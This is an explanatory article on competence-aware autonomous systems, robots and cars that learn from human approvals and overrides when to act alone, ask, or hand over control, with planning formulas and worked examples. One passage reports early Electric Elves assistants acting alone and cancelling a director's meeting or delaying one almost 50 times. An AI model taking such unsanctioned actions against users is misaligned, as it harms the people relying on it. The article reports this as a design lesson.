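# Competence-aware autonomous systems: how robots learn when to act alone and when to ask for help

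## What a competence-aware system is

A competence-aware system (CAS) is a robot or vehicle that decides what to do next together with how much to involve a person. It may act alone, act while a person watches, wait for a person's approval or hand over the controls. It records how the person responds and learns from this which option suits which situation. The aim is to use less of people's time without letting the machine act alone where it shouldn't.

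*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea at a conference on autonomous agents. The six researchers worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Texas at Austin, and Nissan, Renault and Mitsubishi's Alliance Innovation Lab in Silicon Valley. They published a longer account, *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), in the 2023 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Connor Basich's dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), extended the model to several human helpers and to feedback about what people expect the machine to do next. The project's web page, the University of Texas at Austin's *Introspective Autonomy*, lists wheeled robots on both campuses and a Nissan autonomous vehicle as its test machines.

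### Why robots still need people

Many machines labeled "autonomous" are what *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) calls semi-autonomous systems, which can operate alone under some conditions but may need human intervention to reach their goals. A Roomba vacuum cleaner may need someone to free it from a tight corner or carry it upstairs to clean a second floor. The Curiosity rover on Mars stops when its wheels meet unusual resistance, reports to Earth and waits for instructions. CoBot, an office delivery robot, has no arms, so someone has to put the parcel in its basket.

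People can have several kinds of advantage over the machine. They may see or infer more. Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project, admitted in 2012 that the car's sensing and inference could not yet reliably handle a plastic bag blowing in front of it, which it should ignore, or a police officer signalling traffic to stop, whom it should obey. People may also be able to do things the machine can't, such as climb stairs. And sometimes both can do the job but the person does it better, as in Zilberstein's example of removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it.

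A CAS includes people in its model of the world, and most of its distinctive features follow from this. A Roomba's model has no people in it, so its planner computes that a goal upstairs is unreachable, even though its owner could carry it there. A planner that includes human actions can plan to text the owner and wait. It can also avoid what Zilberstein calls dead ends, which are states from which even human help cannot rescue the task, such as a rover with a flat battery and no way to charge it. A machine with no model of human help cannot guarantee by its own reasoning that it will avoid these states.

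Developers try to settle in advance which situations need a person. They might authorise a car to drive itself only on highways, in daylight and in clear weather. Basich and colleagues argue that such a list can only be a starting point, because nobody can enumerate every situation a machine will encounter over months or years in the open world. If the list is too cautious, people supervise things the machine already does well, and if it is too generous, the machine acts alone where it is likely to fail. Developers can make the list too generous by accident, because initial tests can make a system look more capable than it is. The machine's sensors may also miss some hazards, such as black ice on a sidewalk, when a person who knows the weather would keep a closer watch. Testing the robot alone also cannot show how people will respond to it, and according to the University of Texas at Austin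 page, developers cannot foresee how people's confidence in a robot will change after they have watched it make mistakes.

### From levels of automation to adjustable autonomy

Grading how people and machines divide work goes back to undersea operations. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people could operate submersible vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance. Computers had become small and cheap enough to help, but nobody could build a submersible that did the whole job by itself. Much of the report concerns supervisory control, in which a computer runs the device for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over. The report also sets out a ten-step scale of automation. At the bottom, the human does the whole job. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and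 carries it out if the human approves. At the top, the computer does everything and decides whether to tell the human. Later scales, including the SAE International levels that the car industry uses to grade driving automation, grew out of this approach.

A scale of this kind does not specify when a machine should move along it. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998), written at NASA during planning for a crewed Mars mission, addresses that question. It uses the term adjustable autonomy for a system's ability to change its level of autonomy while it operates. A human user, another system or the machine itself may make the change. A Mars rover, for example, needs to drive itself much of the time, because a radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, too long for remote control on lengthy missions, and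 an astronaut on the surface has more useful work to do than steering across safe, uninteresting ground. But the rover will also reach places that are treacherous, or interesting enough that a scientist wants to take control. The paper also makes an engineering argument that still holds: a system that can call for help is simpler to design than one that must handle everything, because much of the effort in the latter goes into situations the machine will probably never meet.

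Choosing the moment to call turned out to be hard. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, ran software assistants called the Electric Elves at their own institute for more than six months, rescheduling meetings and finding speakers. The initial version learned from its users. Whenever a decision came up, the assistant asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future, then fitted one decision tree to the choices and another to the permissions. If the second tree pointed to the user, the assistant waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The group added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone, and things went wrong differently:

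- One assistant over-generalised from its training examples and cancelled a meeting with the division director.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced a decision that it was in no position to make.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying its learned rule correctly; the rule took no account of the nuisance to everybody else.

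The group fixed this by treating the transfer of control as a planning problem. The new version weighed how likely the user was to answer in time, how disruptive it would be to keep others waiting, and how good a decision the assistant could make alone. It could then choose a sequence such as "ask, wait five minutes, decide alone", or postpone the meeting once to allow more time. The group reported that it made many thousands of sensible decisions. Users still wanted to forbid certain actions, so the group added constraints that let them.

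Research on robot learning produced a simpler answer to the same question. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a method in which a robot calculates its confidence in its choice of action and requests a demonstration from a human teacher when that confidence falls below a threshold. Each demonstration raises its confidence in similar situations later. The robot learns when to ask for help, but a demonstration is the only kind of help it can request. Research on adjustable autonomy was already extensive by then and kept growing. *Adjustable autonomy* (Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha, 2019) reviewed 171 papers on the subject.

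Basich and colleagues claimed two additions to this literature in 2020. First, the system models several forms of human help, each tied to its own level of autonomy and requiring a different amount of effort from the person. Watching a car make a turn takes less effort than making the turn, and a planner that recognises only "alone" and "human in control" cannot exploit the difference. Second, the system learns to predict the person's feedback. This is only partly new, since the Electric Elves already modelled whether a user would reply by a given time. A CAS estimates whether the person will approve, refuse, take over or do nothing for each action in each situation, and it uses these estimates before it sets off. For example, a delivery robot that expects trouble at a crosswalk with poor visibility can go through the parking lot instead.

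### The stochastic shortest path problem

To trade the cost of a detour against the cost of bothering somebody, the machine needs a planning problem in which both can appear as numbers. The framework starts from the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), which resembles finding the cheapest route on a map, except that an action may not take you where you intended. An SSP has six parts:

- **S**, a finite set of states. A state describes everything about the situation that the planner takes into account.
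- **A**, a finite set of actions.
- **T**, the transition probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. It depends only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there.
- **C**, the costs. C(s, a) is the positive cost of taking action a in state s.
- **s₀**, the state in which the machine starts.
- **G**, the set of goal states, where the task is over and costs stop.

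A solution is a policy, written π, which assigns an action π(s) to every state. It has to be a policy and not a fixed list of steps because the machine cannot tell beforehand which states it will pass through. The quality of a policy is its expected cost, the average total cost of reaching a goal from a given state:

V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The expected cost from the current state is the cost of the next action plus the expected cost from each state it could lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching that state. Suppose an action costs 1, reaches the goal half the time, and otherwise leaves the machine where it was. Then V = 1 + ½ · 0 + ½ · V, so V = 2, which means the machine needs two tries on average. An optimal policy makes the expected cost as low as possible.

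An optimal policy may not exist, but two standard conditions together guarantee one. At least one policy must be proper, meaning it reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state, and every policy that is not proper must incur infinite cost from at least one state. The second condition prevents a policy from lowering its cost by never reaching a goal. The first can fail when the machine needs help from people, because a person who refuses every request can leave it permanently stuck.

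### A car behind a parked truck

Both the 2020 paper and the journal article use the example of an autonomous car that comes up behind a parked truck on a road with one lane in each direction. To pass, the car must use the oncoming lane, but from behind the truck it cannot detect whether anything is coming. It has three actions: **Stop**, which lets oncoming traffic go by or gives the truck time to move; **Edge**, which moves the car out a little for a better view; and **Go**, which starts the pass.

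In Basich and colleagues' simulation, a state consists of the car's position along the manoeuvre (0 to 4), the position of an oncoming vehicle (0 to 3, or unknown) and whether that vehicle has given way. Every action carries a penalty of 1, and a crash carries a large one. Edge reveals the oncoming traffic if it was unknown, and otherwise moves the car forward with probability 0.5. Go always moves the car forward, and if it ends up in the same position as an oncoming vehicle, they crash. Stop keeps the car in place while the other vehicle moves on or gives way. The 2020 version is harder in one respect, because a vehicle behind may close the gap once the car has pulled out, so that the car can no longer reverse.

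An example with invented figures shows how the planner chooses. Suppose a crash costs 1,000, one Go completes the pass at a cost of 1, and p is the probability that an unseen vehicle is close enough to hit. Going without looking has an expected cost of 1 + 1,000p. Edging out to look costs 1, the pass costs another 1, and waiting if a vehicle is coming costs 5, so the expected total is 2 + 5p. If p is 0.1, the expected cost is 101 for going without looking and 2.5 for looking first. Looking first has the lower expected cost whenever p is above roughly 0.001.

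So far this is ordinary planning for a car with nobody in it. A person in the driver's seat changes the calculation, because they may brake as the car edges out, prefer to be asked, or be happy to let the car proceed on its own. An SSP that describes only the road leaves out these actions and preferences, and a CAS adds them.

### What competence means here

Basich and colleagues define the competence of a CAS, for a given action in a given situation, as the best level of autonomy to use, taking into account the human who is available to help. The best level is the one that would have the lowest expected cost if the system knew the true probabilities of that person's responses. This differs from the everyday sense of competence, in which a competent driver is one who drives well.

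Two supervisors may treat the same car, with identical software, differently. One has watched it pass parked trucks for weeks and leaves it alone. The other takes the wheel every time it edges out. With the second supervisor, trying the manoeuvre under supervision mostly ends in a takeover, so it may well be better for the car to request approval beforehand or let the person drive from the start. The car's competence at edging out is therefore lower with the second supervisor, though it drives no worse. Competence in this sense belongs to the human and the machine as a pair, and a system is only as competent as its human authority (the person whose permission it needs and whose responses it learns from) believes it to be.

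Competence is also not always the highest level that the person permits. The 2020 paper starts from the intuition that true competence is the highest level a system can handle without being overridden, but it formally defines competence by cost, and the two can pick out different levels. A nervous supervisor might permit a high level but intervene so often that a lower one would have a lower cost.

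Other researchers use "competence" to mean something closer to skill. In *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024), an agent's competence is its predicted chance of completing a task. The agent scores several possible courses of action and takes the one most likely to succeed. After five rounds of adaptation, its predictions of success or failure were right 85% of the time. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) similarly treats competency as a machine's own assessment of whether it can complete a task. Both assessments are about the machine, and neither by itself determines how much autonomy to allow it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a five-level scale for software agents, explicitly separates autonomy from capability, since designers can make a capable agent stop regularly for feedback or let a weak one run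 alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

There are decent reasons for the unusual definition. A predicted success rate can guide decisions only if someone chooses a cut-off, such as 95% for entering the oncoming lane, and Basich and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing one arbitrarily. Comparing the costs of the levels removes the need for a cut-off, though someone still has to set the costs of a crash and of a minute of a supervisor's attention. The definition also lets a machine follow limits even when it cannot represent the reasons for them. If a person always takes over on icy mornings, the car can learn to expect that from whatever it does detect about such mornings, even if it has no concept of ice.

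The drawback is that human misjudgement directly affects the measure of competence. An overcautious supervisor makes a good machine count as incompetent, which wastes effort but is fairly safe. An overtrusting supervisor is more worrying, because the system could settle on acting alone in situations it handles badly. The journal article addresses this by assuming that the human understands the machine well enough to prevent any action it cannot perform successfully.

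## Choosing the levels, permissions and costs

Before a CAS can plan anything, its designer has to choose its levels of autonomy, decide where it may use each one, and put a cost on them. A level of autonomy is a set of limits on acting alone, paired with a form of human involvement that makes up for those limits. Basich and colleagues mostly use four. For the car that wants to edge out from behind the parked truck, they work like this:

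| Level | What happens | Possible signals |
|---|---|---|
| l0, no autonomy | The person drives | No feedback |
| l1, verified autonomy | The car asks first, and edges out only if the person approves | Approval, disapproval |
| l2, supervised autonomy | The car edges out while the person watches, ready to take control | Override, no feedback |
| l3, unsupervised autonomy | The car edges out whether or not anybody is watching | No feedback, or an override if somebody is there |

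The person approves or disapproves by speaking or pressing a button, and overrides by braking, accelerating or steering. "No feedback" means they did none of these. Basich and colleagues preferred these simple signals to numerical ratings or full demonstrations because they take little effort to give and leave little doubt about what the person meant. But the signals don't record severity, so a light touch on the brake and an emergency stop both count as one override.

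After a disapproval, the car is still where it was and has to choose a different action, whereas after an override the person drives it and decides where it ends up. In the journal article, the person also supervises the car while it carries out an approved action, so l1 demands more of them than l2 does.

In the 2020 paper, nobody was in the loop at l3, so the car received no signals there. The journal article allows a person who happens to be present to take over, but this is expected to be rare. In both versions, the machine gets nearly all its feedback on its own choices at l1 and l2. At l0 it can observe how the person drives, but it gets no feedback on what it would have done. A designer who provides only human driving (l0) and fully autonomous driving (l3) therefore leaves the machine very little to learn from.

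Other machines may need different levels, and the framework doesn't limit their number. Basich and colleagues cite a surgical robot with four levels. At the lower two, the robot assists a surgeon who is operating, and at the upper two, it operates while the surgeon helps select the strategy.

### When to leave a level out

A level of autonomy is only useful if the person has time to do what it requires of them. In the journal article's overtaking simulation, Basich and colleagues drop verified autonomy because the car makes decisions from second to second, and asking for approval before each one could be impractical or even dangerous. The remaining levels are human control, supervised autonomy and unsupervised autonomy.

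Basich and colleagues had handled the same manoeuvre differently in 2020. They kept all four levels and restricted them by position. Before the car enters the oncoming lane, it may use l0 or l1, so it needs explicit permission to pull out. Once in the oncoming lane, it may use l0 or l2, because it can no longer safely stop and wait for an answer. This looks like the better design where the designer can reliably specify the positions in which the car can safely wait, since a car behind a truck has plenty of time to request permission.

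Designers should hesitate to remove l0, because it lets the person finish the task by hand even if they refuse every request, though perhaps at a high cost.

### Putting the levels in order

In the 2020 paper, the levels form a single line from least to most autonomous. In the journal article, they need only a partial order, in which some pairs of levels are unranked. Suppose a car can either have its passenger watch a manoeuvre or have a remote operator approve it. Watching takes the passenger's attention and approval means waiting, and neither arrangement is plainly more autonomous. Both could be placed between l0 and l3, with neither ranked above the other.

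Formally, Basich and colleagues write lᵢ ≤ lⱼ if and only if, for every task,

V^lᵢ(s₀) ≤ V^lⱼ(s₀)

where V^l is the value of the best policy that uses level l throughout. V is an expected cost elsewhere in the article, so the inequality as printed puts the more expensive level on top. That is hard to square with the group's expectation that higher levels usually cost people less, and the definition makes more sense if V stands for a benefit. Either way it is a strict test, because a single task that reverses the ranking makes two levels incomparable. Even the standard four might fail it: l3 may beat l0 on an empty highway and lose to it at an intersection where the person always takes over. The group arranges them in a line anyway. In practice the order works as the designer's decision about which level the machine should try after which.

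Two levels are adjacent if one ranks above the other and no third level lies between them. A CAS seeks new permissions one adjacent level at a time. A supervisor might hate being asked and never allow l1, but happily watch the car at l2. If the car starts with only l0, it can never reach l2, because it would need permission for l1 first. The designer could avoid this by permitting l2 from the start, or by choosing an order in which l1 does not lie between l0 and l2.

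### The autonomy profile

The autonomy profile, written κ, lists the levels the machine may currently use for each action in each state. For example, κ(behind the truck, Edge) = {l0, l1} means the car may hand over or ask, but may not edge out on its own. The planner considers only policies that stay within these lists. In the journal article's full definition, the list can also depend on the level the machine has just used.

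Basich and colleagues give four kinds of reason for leaving a level off the list:

- **Ethical:** the car may not hand control to a driver who is drowsy or otherwise unfit to drive.
- **Legal:** the car may not drive itself in a school zone.
- **Technical:** the car may not drive itself in snow, which interferes with its perception.
- **Tentative:** the car starts at l1 when it cannot see the oncoming lane, but may later learn to edge out at l3 if the person accepts the risk.

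The ethical example rules out human control, while the legal and technical examples rule out machine control. A car with a drowsy driver in a school zone may therefore have no permitted level left. A designer needs to check that the combined limits always leave at least one level, or that the machine can avoid places where they don't.

Ethical, legal and technical limits stay fixed for the whole deployment, while tentative ones give the person and the machine time to get used to each other. The profile lists only the levels, without recording which limits are fixed, and the formal definition doesn't stop the machine from asking a person to lift a legal limit as it would a tentative one. Only the person's refusal would then keep the legal limit in place. A cautious designer would store the fixed limits separately and never let the machine ask about them.

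The designer can also write no limits and let the profile permit everything, if the operator reliably overrides every action that would break a rule and the machine already knows that they will. Basich and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the designer's effort and the operator's. It seems a poor trade for a school zone, since the designer writes the rule once and the operator has to be alert on every trip.

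### Three separate costs

The planner compares levels by cost, and the framework treats three costs separately. Suppose the car needs a remote operator's approval to pass the truck. It waits 90 seconds for an operator to become free, and the operator takes 10 seconds to answer.

**The cost of the action, C(s, a),** covers the manoeuvre itself, including time, energy and any damage, and doesn't depend on who is involved. A designer could take the time and energy from driving logs, but would need wider accident data for the cost of a crash, because one test car is unlikely to crash often enough to give a good estimate.

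**The cost of autonomy, μ,** is the cost of operating at a particular level. Here it is the 100-second delay, which the designer could estimate by timing real requests. Basich and colleagues also give the example of a machine with limited energy whose levels use sensing of different quality. A designer could measure that machine's battery drain at each level.

**The human cost, ρ,** is the burden the level places on the person. In this case it is 10 seconds of the operator's attention, plus any disruption to their other work. This is the hardest of the three to measure. Multiplying the operator's time by their wage would give a rough estimate but miss differences in effort. A designer could ask people to rate their workload, or give them a second task and measure how much their performance on it drops.

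Keeping the costs separate makes them easier to update. If the company hires more operators, the queue gets shorter and μ falls, but C and ρ can stay as they are. Separate costs also make double counting easier to spot, since the car's wait belongs in μ and the operator's time in ρ.

Both μ and ρ depend on the previous level as well as the new one, so a designer can add a small penalty for changing levels. This discourages the machine from switching back and forth and constantly changing what it requires of the person. But the planner tracks only the previous level, so it can't distinguish a supervisor who has taken over once from one who has done so ten times in the last hour and is tired. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that modeling the person's state would work better.

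To compare policies, the planner still has to combine the three costs, most simply as a weighted sum. The weights determine how many minutes of delay are worth one minute of a person's attention, and that tradeoff can't be determined from logs.

### Where to start the profile

A strict initial profile permits exactly one level for each action in each state. Planning is then as easy as it would be without levels. With three actions and four levels, for example, the planner has three options in each state instead of twelve. But the best policy may lie outside the profile, and depending on the starting point, the machine may never be able to reach it.

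A loose profile permits every level everywhere. It is certain to include the best policy according to the machine's model, but planning takes longer and nothing prevents the machine from acting alone where it shouldn't.

Basich and colleagues recommend something in between, with tighter limits where failure is more serious. A car would start with tight limits around pedestrians, in poor visibility and at large, busy intersections, and might start with looser ones on highways if early tests support it. They set limits this way in their own simulations. The campus delivery robot in the 2020 paper could act alone on clear paths, but started with only l0 and l1 at crosswalks and doors. In the journal article's road-navigation simulation, the car started with all four levels on unobstructed roads, and with all but l3 at intersections and obstructions.

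If the profile is too strict, the person approves the same request again and again, or drives the same easy stretch by hand every day. A machine that may use only l0 is the extreme case, because it collects no verdicts that would justify requesting a higher level. If the profile is too loose, the first sign is a run of overrides if somebody is watching; otherwise there may be no sign until something goes wrong.

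A profile that starts too strict is easier to correct than one that starts too loose, because the procedure a CAS uses to revise its profile only adds levels and never removes them. The planner may still learn to avoid l2 in a given place, because frequent takeovers count against it there. It can't learn to avoid l3 this way if nobody is present to take over. This is a good reason to allow l3 sparingly at the start.

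### How SAE's levels differ

The car industry's levels of driving automation inspired Basich and colleagues' l0 to l3, but the two scales serve different purposes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the industry's six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the feature does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. Level 4 needs no such person as long as the car stays within certain conditions, and Level 5 removes those conditions.

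The 2021 edition is still current. ISO, the international standards body, published a technically equivalent text under the same title that year and still lists it. DIN, its German counterpart, lists a planned successor, on which work began in August 2023.

SAE International applies its levels to driving features. One car may have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is on. A CAS chooses a level for each action, so it might drive up to the truck at l3, ask permission to pull out at l1 and complete the pass at l2, all with the same software.

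The manufacturer assigns a feature's SAE level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level, and poor performance does not automatically change it. A Level 4 feature in a test car remains Level 4 even though a safety driver has to supervise it. In a CAS, the same car with the same driver would operate at l2. If that driver kept taking over, the car's competence in those situations could fall, but its SAE level would stay the same.

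SAE International also says that its level numbers don't imply a ranking, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. A CAS needs some ranking because it has to select which level to try next. The CAS level l1 also has no SAE equivalent, because no SAE level is based on asking permission before a manoeuvre. None of the standard CAS levels matches SAE Level 3, where a person may look away but must respond when called.

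The closest SAE counterpart to an autonomy profile is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a feature should work, such as road types, weather and lighting. The manufacturer defines it for the whole feature, and all the conditions have to hold at once. An autonomy profile can change with experience and can also distinguish between actions, so that a car may wait behind the truck unsupervised but not edge out. SAE International mentions that a company may also restrict where a feature operates for business reasons, such as revenue or its tolerance for risk. Basich and colleagues' four kinds of limit don't include this one.

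A manufacturer could use both schemes together. A feature sold as Level 2 requires the driver to supervise it whenever it is on, so a CAS running that feature should never have l3 in its profile, no matter how rarely the driver intervenes.

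## Writing and solving the planning problem

Once a designer has chosen the levels, permissions and costs, a CAS plans its route and its level of autonomy for each action together, as a single problem. If it fixed the lowest-cost route first and chose the levels afterwards, the route could take it through places where it needs constant help. The problem is still an SSP, but every state and action now includes a level of autonomy.

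### States and actions with a level attached

The construction has a forerunner. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, paired each state with whoever is in control, the person or the vehicle, and each action with whoever should be in control next. A CAS uses levels in place of the two drivers:

- A state becomes a pair (s, l), where s is the situation on the road and l is the level the car used for its last action.
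- An action becomes a pair (a, l′), where a is what the car does and l′ is the level at which it does it.
- The start is s₀ paired with some level. The goals are usually the old goal states paired with every level, since it rarely matters how the car was operating when it arrived.

Suppose the person drove up to the parked truck and the car now asks for permission to edge out. The state is (behind the truck, l0) and the action is (Edge, l1). In the next state, the last level is l1.

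The state has to include the last level because an SSP has no other memory. Basich and colleagues expect a person who was already supervising to understand better what the car is doing, and so to override less often, than one who wasn't. Without the last level, the planner would have to use one override probability for both and couldn't apply the penalty for changing levels.

Since the last level reveals little about how tired or attentive a person is, other models represent the person more directly. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes the human's propensity to take over as a number in the switching rule. When this number is higher, a smaller advantage of human control is enough to trigger a takeover, so an alert operator steps in earlier than a tired or trusting one. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026)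 includes the person's attention in the state.

### What happens at each level

The planner next needs the probability that the car ends up in situation s′ after taking action a at level l′. Three components go into it. T(s, a, s′) describes what happens when the car carries out the action itself. The feedback profile λ gives the probability of each signal from the person. The third, τ(s, a, s′), is the probability that a person who takes control during action a leaves the car in s′. The car estimates λ and τ from experience. Writing T̄ for the combined probability, the rule is:

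| Chosen level | Journal article | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | τ | τ |
| l1 | λ(approval) · T̄ at l2 + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s] | λ(approval) · T + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s] |
| l2 | λ(no feedback) · T + λ(override) · τ | λ(no feedback) · T + λ(override) · τ |
| l3 | λ(no feedback) · T + λ(override) · τ | T |

The bracket [s′ = s] equals 1 if the situation hasn't changed and 0 if it has. (The journal article labels the cases with l, its symbol for the last level, but they only make sense for the chosen one.)

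To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose the car can see the oncoming lane, so Edge moves it forward half the time, and a person who takes over always moves it forward. The person approves 80% of requests and overrides 10% of supervised attempts. At l2, the car moves forward with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. At l1, it first needs approval, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44. The probability is 1 at l0 and, if nobody intervenes, 0.5 at l3.

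*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) restates the original rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 at l1. That rule assumes that a person who approves an action will not intervene afterwards. The journal version seems more realistic, since someone who approves a pass may still hit the brake when a motorcycle appears.

Both versions assume that a refusal leaves the situation unchanged, as if oncoming traffic stood still while the person considered the request. This is harmless for a robot at a closed door but not for a car in traffic. Both versions also assume that the person is equally likely to agree each time the car repeats the request, however recently they refused. In one model of authorisation, Shekhar and colleagues avoid both problems by passing control after a refusal to the person, who then chooses the next action.

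### Costs, permissions and competence

Written out, the weighted sum of the three costs is:

C̄ = w₁ · C + w₂ · μ + w₃ · ρ

The 2020 version allows any function that combines the three costs. Basich and colleagues mention stricter schemes, such as ranking the costs so that a lower-ranked cost is used only to break ties, but warn that their proofs may not hold for these schemes.

The lowest expected cost from a state then satisfies

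V(s, l) = min [ C̄ + Σ T̄ · V(s′, l′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next situations s′, and the minimum runs over every pair (a, l′) that the autonomy profile κ permits in that state. The profile is a hard limit. If κ rules out l3 at an intersection, no saving, however large, will make the planner choose it there. A designer who gave l3 a high cost instead would be relying on that cost to outweigh every possible saving.

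The same quantities give the formula for competence. Let Q\* be the total expected cost of taking action a at level l′ now and planning optimally afterwards. Then

χ((s, l), a) = argmin Q\*((s, l), (a, l′); λᴴ)

where argmin picks the level l′ with the lowest cost among all levels in L, and λᴴ stands for the person's true feedback probabilities. Because Q\* covers the rest of the trip, a level that costs little now can still lose if it tends to leave the car somewhere awkward. The calculation also needs an accurate τ, although the formula doesn't show it.

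The planner's choice can differ from this because it uses an estimate of the person's responses and considers only permitted levels. A car may be operating below its competence because its estimate of the supervisor's responses is wrong, or because the estimate is right but the higher level isn't permitted. More feedback corrects the estimate, but permitting the higher level requires a change to κ.

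### When no plan reaches the goal

Adding a person to a sound SSP can produce a problem with no solution. Basich and colleagues prove this with an example in which the machine has only one level of autonomy, where it must ask before every action, and the person always says no, so the machine never leaves its starting state. If each refused request costs 5, the expected cost V must satisfy V = 5 + V, which no finite number does. Every policy has infinite expected cost, so the planner can't use cost to choose between them.

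The proof depends on the chance of approval being exactly zero. If the person agreed 1% of the time, the machine would have a proper policy, which is to keep asking until the person agrees. But this would take 100 requests on average, too many for the machine to be useful in practice.

Keeping level l0, at which the person is certain to be able to complete any action, fixes the problem. The cost of handing over also limits how long it seems worthwhile to keep asking. With the navigation costs used below, handing over has a lower expected cost than asking again once the chance of approval falls below about 38%.

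This repair works only if l0 is available wherever the machine might otherwise get stuck, and the rule about drowsy drivers can make it unavailable. The person also has to take over when asked, but a CAS doesn't model the handover. Wray and colleagues modeled it because a driver may be distracted or have too little time. In their model, a request to transfer control succeeds only with some probability. The vehicle notifies the driver with growing persistence and can abort by pulling over. It reaches a dead end if it is still in control when it enters a road it can't drive on.

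*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers two other repairs for machines that have nobody to help them. The first sets a finite penalty D for giving up. Whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, the machine stops and incurs D. For a delivery robot, D might be the cost of bringing the parcel back. A seemingly simpler rule, which applies D only when the machine enters a dead end, can give a state with a slim chance of success a higher expected cost than a state with none, because the machine incurs the cost of the attempt and then probably D as well.

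The second repair is for failures too serious to weigh against cost, such as a death on Mount Everest. The planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one with the lowest cost. A designer could use this method for a robot whose failure would endanger somebody, but it is poorly suited to delivering parcels because it would accept any increase in cost for a tiny gain in the chance of success.

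### Solving it, and how fast it grows

The textbook method for an SSP is value iteration. It starts with a guess at the cost of every state, then repeatedly recalculates each one from the equation for V until the values converge. For an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time, a first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the correct answer of 2. For the person who always refuses, the estimates grow without limit, from 5 to 10 to 15 and so on.

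Value iteration updates every state, including those the car will never visit. Basich and colleagues solved their models with LRTDP (labelled real-time dynamic programming), one of a family of methods that avoid much of this work. These methods begin at the known starting state with estimates that never exceed the true costs. They update only the states that the policy with the lowest estimated cost could reach, so they never examine in detail a route that has a high cost even on an optimistic estimate. Kolobov and colleagues found that such methods can handle dead ends that are avoidable from the starting state, because the estimated cost of a dead end keeps rising until the policy avoids it. LRTDP needs a small change, or it may keep updating the dead end forever.

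Adding levels makes the problem larger, but not unmanageably so. The numbers of states and actions each grow by a factor of |L|, the number of levels, so the planner has |L|² times as many state–action pairs to consider. Without levels, the overtaking simulation has 50 states, from five car positions, five values for the oncoming vehicle and two for whether it has given way. With three actions, that makes 150 pairs. Three levels increase this to 150 states and nine actions, or 1,350 pairs, though a restrictive κ removes many of them.

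Extra features are a bigger worry than extra levels because each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations. Ten of them multiply it by 1,024, so a designer can't include everything a supervisor might care about.

The tables can also be hard to maintain. Shekhar and colleagues point out that when a model mixes a person's judgement into its transition probabilities, a change in how the person judges proposals may mean revising many entries. They specify the judgement separately from its consequences, and the result is still a standard planning problem. The CAS rule already has some of this benefit, because when new feedback changes λ, the car can recompute T̄ without changing its model of the road.

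All of this assumes that the car knows which state it is in. The car behind the truck doesn't know whether anything is coming, so the simulation includes "unknown" as a possible value. This works for one hidden vehicle, but it can't represent a 70% chance that something is coming. If the car has only probabilities over states, it isn't clear which state the person's feedback was about or what competence means. The journal article left both problems open. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* later extended the model to this partially observable setting.

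### Comparing the levels at an intersection

In the journal article's road-navigation simulation, the car starts with permission to use l0, l1 and l2 at an intersection. Human control costs 10. Verified autonomy costs 2, plus 3 if the person refuses. Supervised autonomy costs 1, plus 10 if the person overrides, which includes the cost of the person finishing the manoeuvre.

Let q be the probability that the person accepts the action, and suppose that the person drives after a refusal. The added costs are then:

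- **Human control:** 10
- **Verified:** 2 + (1 − q)(3 + 10) = 15 − 13q
- **Supervised:** 1 + (1 − q) · 10 = 11 − 10q

| q | Human control | Verified | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 13.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Supervised autonomy has a lower cost than human control once q exceeds 0.1. An override costs no more than handing over control at the start, so the car risks an extra cost of only 1 by trying the manoeuvre under supervision. Verified autonomy never has the lowest cost of the available options.

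Verified autonomy needs a more expensive override. If an override costs D, supervised autonomy costs 1 + (1 − q)D, and verified autonomy is cheaper when

D > 13 + 1/(1 − q)

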